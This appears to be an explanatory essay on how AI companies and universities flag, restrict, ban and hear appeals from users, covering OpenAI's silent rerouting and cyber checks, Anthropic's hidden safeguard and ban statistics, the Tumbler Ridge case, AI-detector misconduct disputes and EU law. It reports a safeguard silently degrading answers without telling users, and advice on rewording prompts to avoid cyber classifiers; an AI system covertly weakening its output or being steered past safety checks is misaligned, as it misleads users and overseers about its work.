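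The policy was therefore public in February, but users were not told when it was applied to them. A programmer who had read the launch announcement would know that rerouting was possible, but might still spend an afternoon rewriting prompts because the answers had got worse. Vaughan points out that a business might also name the wrong model in its records for auditors. Somebody comparing models for a purchase or a scientific study could publish false results.

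Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 raised the same problem in June, for requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune reports. Willison reproduces the company's argument for secrecy, which was that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. A hidden one can target a narrower set of requests and wrongly affect fewer people. When Anthropic made the limits visible, it warned that false positives might increase.

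The choice is between fewer errors that users can't see and more errors that they can. Visible errors seem preferable unless they are far more numerous, because a user who knows about a fallback can switch to another product within minutes, while one who doesn't may build on weaker code for weeks.

The hidden safeguard contrasts oddly with Anthropic's rules for Claude itself. Under the constitution, Claude may decline without giving its reasons, but should not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best work. The safeguard did something very similar at the level of the whole system.

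### Checks on every request

OpenAI also responds to patterns of use. It says an additional safety check for GPT-5.6 can start when the current request or answer looks risky, or when the account has recently sent many biology or cybersecurity requests that automated systems consider potentially risky. In the second case, checks may run for a time on every request the account sends to the two stronger versions of the model, including requests unrelated to either subject. A developer could wait longer for help with a letter to their landlord because they worked on login code last week.

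The user sees a message that the request needs extra checks, which can take time. The answer appears if it passes; otherwise, the user learns only that the content can't be shown. OpenAI offers a faster, less capable version, GPT-5.6 Luna, which does not use these checks. The user decides whether to switch to it, which is an improvement on the silent rerouting in February.

OpenAI accurately states that a notice is not a finding of misconduct, and schools could copy that statement. It protects the user's reputation more than their time, because the delay starts without any such finding. Without a finding, the user also has nothing definite to dispute. The page does not promise to identify the earlier requests that led to the checks, and negative feedback on an answer does not immediately lift the checks.

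A few seconds' delay may be fair even on such weak evidence, because it is among the mildest responses and, by the rule described earlier, a mild response needs much less certainty than a severe one. But the same innocent person can be delayed repeatedly, since new activity that looks risky can extend the temporary period of checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one flagged day starts a week of checks and each further flagged day restarts the week. If innocent work triggers a flag on 20% of days for a security engineer and 1% of days for a web designer, and the days are independent, the engineer will be under checks 79% of the time (1 − 0.8^7) and the designer 7% of the time.

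The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex gives some idea of how reliable such flags are, though it concerns an earlier model. OpenAI used two classifiers in sequence. The first, a fast model, picked out anything related to cybersecurity, with its threshold set to catch at least 90% of such content. The second used reasoning to classify that content as low-risk, high-risk or plainly harmful. Experts labelled difficult examples to test this second model.

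| | User prompts | Model responses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risky examples that it flagged | 77.8% | 88.8% |
| Share of its flags that were right | 37.1% | 24.1% |

Three out of four flagged responses in this test were therefore not risky enough to deserve a flag. OpenAI deliberately accepted more false flags in order to catch more dangerous use. The examples were borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so the figures don't apply to ordinary traffic. But a security engineer sends borderline requests all day, so the share of her flags that are false may be closer to the figure in this test than to the average.

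OpenAI used the results to route requests to a weaker model and record strikes against accounts, and experts reviewed cases as they became more serious. Strikes add up, but as the earlier arithmetic showed, repeated flags on the same kind of innocent work add little evidence of guilt. Vaughan reports that repeated flags could lead Codex to reroute all of an account's requests. He lists complaints about wrongful flags on several kinds of ordinary work, including an April 2026 complaint from a user who was tidying up their own program's interface.

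Innocent users then get advice on how to avoid suspicion. Vaughan suggests describing the project's defensive purpose in a file that Codex reads, and asking it to find weaknesses "so we can fix them before release". OpenAI recommends focusing on a defensive result and leaving out attack details that the task doesn't need, but adds that new wording does not change whether a request is allowed. Leaving out unnecessary attack details may make the answer itself safer, but stating good intentions may not help, since such statements did not reliably reduce refusals in the tests described earlier.

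### Suspension

A business that builds its product on OpenAI's models may lose access to them because of a single customer. For GPT-5, OpenAI says it may first delay an answer while it runs a check. If a business's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning email. If the risky requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the business's access.

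A business can attach a "safety identifier" to each request it sends to OpenAI. This is a code that shows which customer made the request without giving a name, so OpenAI can act against that customer alone. Without the codes, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation for suspicious cybersecurity activity. If a tutoring company with 10,000 students used no codes and one student kept asking how to break into the school's network, the other 9,999 could lose access to their tutor too.

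The codes protect those students but can be very hard on the one who is flagged. When OpenAI is highly confident that a customer has broken its rules, it blocks their code from all its models. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual code, so a customer blocked by mistake has no way to regain access under that code. They may also not know whom to complain to, because OpenAI can send its notices to the business, which decides what to tell its customer.

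A determined attacker can often get round a suspension by opening another account, which OpenAI asks businesses to prevent. An innocent person who respects the decision stays locked out, so suspension can be harder on people who obey the rules than on those it is meant to stop.

### Reporting a user to the police

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. According to DW, she shot her mother and stepbrother at home, and five children and a teacher at a school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

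OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its automated systems had flagged conversations describing scenarios of gun violence, according to the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC. CP24 (2026) reports that staff considered telling the police but decided the conversations did not justify it. The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting them, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient".

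OpenAI's reviewers seem to have disagreed about whether to call the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, describes about a dozen employees looking at the account, some of whom wanted to call. OpenAI's policy at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" for a police referral. The company also argued that reporting users too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced.

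A rule that requires a threat to be both credible and imminent will miss people who plan slowly. Somebody who writes about shooting people eight months before doing so may be a credible threat long before they are an imminent one. Dropping the imminence requirement would catch more of these people, but it would also cover far more people who write about violence and never commit any, such as novelists or angry teenagers.

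To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts for violent content in one year, and 10 of the account owners later attack someone.

| Rule for reporting | Accounts reported | Future attackers reported | Others reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every banned account | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 |
| Credible threats | 1,000 | 7 | 993 |
| Threats both credible and imminent | 100 | 3 | 97 |

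Even under the strictest rule, 97% of the reports concern people who would not have attacked anyone. Moving from the strictest rule to the middle one adds reports on four more attackers and 896 other people. If a police visit stopped one attacker in four, the middle rule would prevent one more attack a year and lead to 896 more needless reports.

Many people would accept some false reports to prevent an attack that could kill eight people, if a report led to a calm conversation with the police. They might not if officers arrived armed, or if the report stayed on someone's record. The harm of a false report depends largely on what the police do with it, so a company needs to know that to set a sensible threshold for reporting. People who fear being reported may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and lose a chance of being persuaded to get help.

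We can't tell from the Tumbler Ridge case where the threshold for reporting users to the police should be, because the case became known through its outcome. We don't know how many other people OpenAI had banned for similar conversations, or how many of them harmed anyone. OpenAI's decision not to report the shooter looks reckless if there were five such people, but if there were 50,000, reporting them all would have overwhelmed the police. Even if officers had visited her in June 2025, they might not have prevented the shooting the following February.

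The ban was a poor compromise. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the shooter's second account only after the RCMP had named her. Its systems for stopping banned users from returning had failed. OpenAI had closed the account it found worrying, but she went on using ChatGPT through one it had not connected to her. A ban without a report can leave the company knowing less than before about someone who might be dangerous, and it takes the service away from harmless users without making anyone safer.

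## Appeals and the correction of mistakes

An appeal can correct a mistake only if the accused person can present their case to someone able and willing to change the decision. In practice, this has seven requirements.

| What the person needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Notice | They don't appeal, because they don't know that anything happened |
| A reason | They have to guess what they did and which rule it broke |
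| The evidence | They can't point out a mistake in it |
| A way to rebut it | Their drafts or explanation never reach the reviewer |
| An independent reviewer | Whoever made the mistake gets to repeat it |
| Speed | The penalty does its damage before anyone lifts it |
| Repair of the record | A mistaken flag counts against them the next time |

If an appeals process lacks one safeguard, such as a timely decision, the others can be nearly useless. Australian Catholic University cleared Madeleine, the nursing student, but by then her transcript had read "results withheld" for six months.

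### Orion Newby's essay

Orion Newby started at Adelphi University, near New York City, in August 2024. He is autistic and joined Bridges, Adelphi's $5,000-a-semester support programme for students with disabilities. That November, he submitted a history essay on Christianity and Islam that he had worked on with a Bridges tutor. His teacher, Micah Oelze, gave it zero. Turnitin had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated, and Oelze also thought it did not sound like Newby or any other college student.

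Oelze and Newby met on November 20. Oelze reported afterwards that Newby had denied using AI but said he had used Grammarly. According to Newsday, Newby says he had mentioned help with grammar from a tutor. Oelze filed a violation report the same day, and Newby sent written objections. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written.

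On December 3 Michael LaCombe, Adelphi's academic integrity officer, notified Newby that Oelze had found him responsible. Newby had 30 days to attend a plagiarism workshop, or the university would block his registration. Oelze then emailed Newby to say he had expected LaCombe's office to make its own decision, but the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again.

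Newby appealed on December 5. LaCombe rejected the appeal two days later, writing that a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence good enough. The workshop was a mild penalty, but a second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion, and Newby was in his first semester. His mother told Newsday that this left the family no choice but to sue. They spent a six-figure sum on legal costs.

The lawsuit was a state case, though some accounts describe it as federal. Marber (2026) decided *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* on January 28 in the Supreme Court of New York for Nassau County, which is a trial court despite its name. Newby used a procedure called Article 78, under which a judge asks only whether the university had a sound basis for its decision and substantially followed its own rules, and does not retry the accusation.

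Marber found that Adelphi had failed on both counts. Its rules entitled students to an adviser of their choice, but Newby had been unable to consult one about the charge. They also entitled students to a meaningful opportunity to be heard, but LaCombe had not considered the two contrary detector results. Newby's right to appeal meant little because the appeal went to LaCombe, who had issued the original decision. Marber annulled the finding, cancelled the penalty and ordered Adelphi to expunge the violation from Newby's record.

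Her other ground is less convincing. She held that Oelze's email undermined the charge, but he wrote that he had expected somebody else to decide, not that he had changed his mind about the essay.

Marber made no finding on whether Newby used AI or whether Turnitin is reliable. The two 0% scores would not have settled whether Newby used AI, since many detectors miss a good deal of AI text, and a student who had used AI could probably find one that did not flag the essay. But a university that relies on one detector's score has no good reason to ignore the scores from two others.

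Newby therefore had notice, a stated charge and a quick answer, and could send in his evidence. The appeal failed because the wrong person judged it and disregarded what Newby sent. Repairing his record took 14 months from when he was given the zero grade. Marber did not grant his request to get his tuition and costs back, and her order doesn't mention the essay's grade.

### Complaints in England and Wales

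Students in England and Wales can complain about their university to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which is free and doesn't require a lawyer. In July 2025 the OIA published summaries of six cases involving AI. Five were about accused students, four of whom succeeded at least in part or had their case reconsidered. The OIA chose which cases to publish, so these figures don't show how often such complaints succeed.

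In one case described in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), Turnitin flagged an international student's coursework, and the university called the student to a viva, an oral exam about the work. The examiners decided that the student didn't understand the work well enough to have written it. The student objected that a long time had passed since submission, and said they had used Grammarly believing it was allowed. The university replied only that "the grounds had not been met".

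The OIA upheld the complaint. The university had shown the student none of its evidence before the viva, and the examiners had asked about the subject but given the student no chance to explain how they had worked on the assignment. A conversation can provide evidence that a detector doesn't, as Schnell argued, but the questions here mostly tested knowledge and memory. Answers to such questions don't reliably show whether a student wrote the essay.

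Another student's case shows why the accused needs to see the evidence. A misconduct panel recorded that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA read the full transcript of the viva and found that the student had said only that they used Google to look up synonyms. The university had also failed to ask for notes and drafts, which its procedures required, and had not considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for second-language writers. The OIA upheld only part of the complaint, because the student had received more help from another person than the proofreading rules allowed.

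The clearest correction concerned an autistic student who had received a zero. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) reports that a detector had flagged an earlier essay by the student, and that the university later accepted that no AI was involved. The OIA found that the university had not properly considered the student's planning and preparation for the second essay. The university then reconsidered the case and decided there had been no misconduct.

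The OIA sometimes rejects students' complaints. According to the OIA summary, it rejected one from a student who had told examiners that AI helped write their dissertation but had not declared its use. It also rejected one from an MBA student who had run a marker's feedback through a detector and accused the marker of using AI. The university argued that detectors are not conclusive, and the OIA agreed that the marker's account deserved more weight.

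Guidance published with the cases puts the burden of proof on the university. On that principle, a panel may not start from a score and ask the student to explain it away, which is what the panels in Melbourne and at Australian Catholic University did.

The OIA has limits too. In the Grammarly and synonym cases it recommended that the university reconsider, which left the decision with the same institution. It also says it receives only a small number of complaints about AI, although universities report handling more cases. The service is free, but it doesn't help students who accept a penalty because they are tired of the dispute, or who don't know the service exists.

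### Two unresolved lawsuits

Thierry Rignol, a French businessman, was studying for an executive MBA at Yale when he took a four-hour final exam in spring 2024. The rules banned AI and the internet. Of the 72 exams, a teaching assistant flagged only his, partly because of its length. A professor then found that GPTZero rated some answers as likely AI-generated and that at least one answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's. The professor wrote that his team had wondered whether anyone could produce such polished answers in four hours, but had not investigated this.

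eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026) describes how Yale repeatedly asked Rignol in August for the Microsoft Word document behind his exam. At a hearing in November, he said he had no Word document because he had used Apple's Pages. He sent the Pages file within an hour, but asked to wait until the following week to bring in his laptop. That evening the committee found him guilty of "not being forthcoming" and suspended him for a year. Later that month it also found that he had broken the exam rules, and gave him an F.

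Rignol denies using AI. *John Doe v. Yale University* (2025), the original complaint filed by his lawyers, Nesenoff & Miltenberg, alleges that he received some of the evidence only after the original hearing date and never received the rest. It also alleges that Yale added both later charges without giving him notice or a chance to answer them. Under Yale's rules, as the complaint describes them, a student may appeal within the university against the severity of a penalty but not against the finding of guilt, even if that finding is mistaken.

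No court has decided whether these allegations are true, and a judge has expressed some scepticism. She or a colleague asked at a hearing whether a reasonable person who kept getting requests for a Word file would have replied that he had used Pages. The question is a fair one about Rignol's conduct, but it has little bearing on whether AI wrote his answers.

Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension* reports that Rignol lost both his bid to graduate with his classmates and the right to sue anonymously. In November 2025 the judge paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Rignol v. Yale University et al* (2025). By August 2026, long after his one-year suspension had ended, Rignol was on his third amended complaint, with 13 claims and no trial expected soon. Anyone who searches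 for his name can now find the accusation, and would still find it if he won.

A student suing the University of Michigan as Jane Doe alleges that a graduate instructor mistook the effects of her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder on her writing for signs of AI use. ClickOnDetroit's *University of Michigan sued by student accused of using AI* (2026) reports that she gave the university medical documents and received a "No record" grade for the course. The Independent's *University of Michigan student accused of using AI for college papers sues* reports her claim that the university rejected her evidence and blocked her from graduating. She has appealed within the university and filed a complaint with the U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights.

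The fullest account of the Michigan case's progress is the *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) from GradPilot, a company that sells help with student essays. It reports that the court refused an injunction in May 2026 and had not yet ruled on a motion to dismiss. The case does not involve an AI detector. Doe alleges that the instructor gave her outline to an AI model and treated the resemblance between the model's essay and hers as proof. If so, the test was badly flawed, because two essays written from the same outline will resemble each other whoever wrote them.

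GradPilot lists six American lawsuits over accusations of AI use. Newby had won his case, schools were ahead or had won in two, and three were pending, including those against Yale and Michigan. The University of Minnesota expelled one of the losing students, Haishan Yang, based on GPTZero results and faculty judgement, and a state appeals court upheld the expulsion in February 2026. None of the courts had ruled on whether a detector is valid. Judges mostly examine procedure, so a university that reaches the wrong answer through a fair process may well win.

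### Anthropic's bans

AI companies handle far more appeals. Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it reverses. The first counts appeared in *Platform Security* (2025), followed by *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and two editions from 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the company's rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
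|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

The overturn rate is the number of reversals divided by the number of appeals. It is slightly imprecise because Anthropic may receive an appeal in one period and decide it in the next.

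Between the last two periods, bans and appeals rose almost eightfold, but reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic gives no reason. It may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have got better at spotting mistakes. The mix of bans may also have changed. In its 2025 reports, Anthropic described bans as enforcement of its usage policy, which covers what people may do with Claude. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in January, also mentions the company's terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves. The later totals may therefore include kinds of ban that the earlier ones left out.

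The 10.6% overturn rate covers only people who appealed, not all innocent users, so it is not a false positive rate.

The overturn rate also doesn't show what share of bans were wrong, since about 96% of banned users did not appeal. If every user Anthropic wrongly banned in early 2026 appealed and won, there were 42,000 wrongful bans, or 0.4% of the total. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, there were about 1.2 million. The true number could be outside this range, because reviewers also make mistakes. For example, a company that rejected every appeal would have an overturn rate of zero, however many innocent people it had banned.

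The bans also cover very different accusations. Anthropic lists repeated breaches of its usage policy, breaches of its terms and opening an account from an unsupported location as reasons for a ban. A user can perhaps disprove the last with evidence of where they were, but a claim about what they meant to do with some code is much harder to check. A security researcher can therefore learn little about her own chances on appeal from an average over all bans. The average also leaves out everyone whom a classifier refused, delayed or sent to a weaker model without a ban.

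Appeals correct only a limited share of mistakes even when reviewers are good:

share of wrongful bans corrected = share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed

Suppose 35% of innocent users appeal, ten times the rate for banned users in general, and reviewers never err. The 42,000 reversals would then mean 120,000 wrongful bans, with 78,000 innocent people still locked out. A company that wants to correct most of its mistakes also has to look for them itself, for example by having people review a random sample of unappealed bans.

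To appeal, a banned user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form. Anthropic's Safeguards team investigates appeals, and also designs the detection systems and enforces the rules. Different people on the team may handle each job, but Anthropic doesn't promise that, or a deadline for replies. It warns that replies are slower than usual because of a recent launch and more email. The count in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July, works out at about 2,200 appeals a day.

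Banned users can download their data without waiting for a decision on their appeal, though Anthropic may restrict what they get, depending on the violation. This limits the harm to an innocent person, who can at least continue the work elsewhere.

Users who receive a warning instead of a ban can dispute it by email. A warning to a business that builds on Claude reflects a pattern across its whole account, so the business may not have a single request it can explain.

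### OpenAI's routes

Someone whose account OpenAI has deactivated can appeal through the link in the notification email, or through a web form if they can't find the email. OpenAI directs people who lost access without any email to a support chat, and asks them for their user and organisation IDs and any relevant context.

When a business loses access to a model over suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI tells it to contact support if it needs access back before "the 7-day period ends". A time limit helps people who never appeal. But a week can be a long time for a firm whose product has stopped working, and regaining access when the limit expires doesn't show that the flag was wrong. If the flag stays on the account, it may count towards the next restriction.

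Users' complaints on OpenAI's forum suggest where appeals may fail, though they are one-sided and don't prove that OpenAI was wrong about anyone. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, sergeykomlev writes that support treated his first appeal as final and referred every later message back to it. Someone replying on the forum from OpenAI's side called the request for clearer explanations useful feedback but gave no date for any change.

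*Account Deactivated*, a user's post, quotes a message in which OpenAI upheld "a warning" and refused to consider further appeals, but the user says OpenAI had closed the account. If the quotation is accurate, the reviewer may have looked at the wrong decision, and the user could not appeal again to point that out.

OpenAI has some reason to withhold details, because an attacker who learns exactly which request triggered a warning can reword it and try again. This justifies hiding the threshold for a warning more than hiding what the warning was about. Someone who asked for help with a data theft already has a good idea of what OpenAI objected to, while an innocent programmer may have none. Naming the conversation and the rule would therefore help innocent users most. OpenAI might reasonably make an exception for accounts that send hundreds of variations of one request.

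### Proving who you are

Security workers can also apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives approved people and organisations fuller use of OpenAI's models. It now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and Daybreak Red requires a separate approval. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that the company may ask applicants about their organisation, defensive work and identity, and that approval is not automatic. For individuals, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists things to check, including the subscription plan, identity verification and hardware security keys (small devices that prove who is signing in).

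This approval gives OpenAI better evidence than a typed claim of permission, but it isn't an appeal, because it changes how the company treats future requests without deciding whether an earlier flag was a mistake. It covers only a particular person or service, workspace, model and product, so a tester approved through her employer may not be covered on her own account.

Many innocent people can't use these routes. Some have no identity document that the system accepts, or do sensitive research under a pseudonym. Students and volunteers may have no organisation to vouch for them. People who use OpenAI's models through another company's product depend on that company to take up their case.

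Identity checks can also make mistakes. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, a user reports passing verification and working without trouble for almost two months. The system then flagged a security task, and the user could no longer verify. After appealing to support without success, the user cancelled the subscription. This is again only one side of the story, but the user quotes support as saying that it could neither explain the result nor override it.

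As more honest users get verified, those who can't may look more suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 defenders and 100 attackers ask similar questions, and that 700 of the defenders and five of the attackers get verified. The unverified group then contains 200 defenders and 95 attackers, so attackers make up 32% of it, compared with 10% of all users. A company that set its classifier to reflect this higher share would be stricter with the 200 unverified defenders, even though their conduct hasn't changed.

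### What EU law requires

European law guarantees some parts of a working appeal, but different laws cover different organisations. Most of these laws were not written with AI assistants in mind.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, sets two relevant levels of duty. The first applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. Under Article 17, a hosting service that suspends or closes an account over content that is illegal or breaks its terms must generally give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts the service relied on, the law or contract term it applied, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. A warning that said only "Cyber Abuse" would fall well short of this if Article 17 applied to it.

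The second level applies to online platforms, which also distribute their users' content to the public. Platforms other than small firms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. They may not decide those complaints by automated means alone, and they must reverse mistakes without undue delay. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. These duties come close to meeting the seven requirements, though the law doesn't set a fixed number of days for an answer.

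It is much less clear when an assistant counts as either kind of service. A web page that a user publishes through an assistant fits the definition of platform content fairly well, but a private conversation does not, because nobody distributes it to the public. Whether storing a private conversation counts as hosting is debatable. Anthropic takes the position in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that the law covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. Two users banned for similar requests could therefore have different rights depending on which feature each was using.

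The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies more widely, covering universities and companies established in the EU and companies elsewhere that offer services to people there. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for decisions that are required by a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still insist on human involvement, give their side and contest the decision.

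Much depends on the words "solely" and "significant". A single refusal from a chatbot is unlikely to be significant enough, but closing an account that somebody's livelihood depends on might be, and so might failing a student. A university could argue that it never relies solely on a detector's score, because a lecturer always makes the final decision. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if somebody else draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a panel that nearly always follows Turnitin, although the case was about lending.

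Under the AI Act, AI systems that monitor students and detect prohibited behaviour during tests are high-risk. Their suppliers will have to manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and design the software so that people can oversee it. Schools that use it will have to assign competent staff to oversee it and tell students that it is in use. The category covers webcam monitoring in an exam far more clearly than it covers a detector that reads an essay written at home. It doesn't cover the classifiers that an AI company uses to screen its customers.

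These duties were supposed to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a student in the EU who is wrongly flagged by exam software has to rely mainly on the GDPR, national law and the university's own rules.
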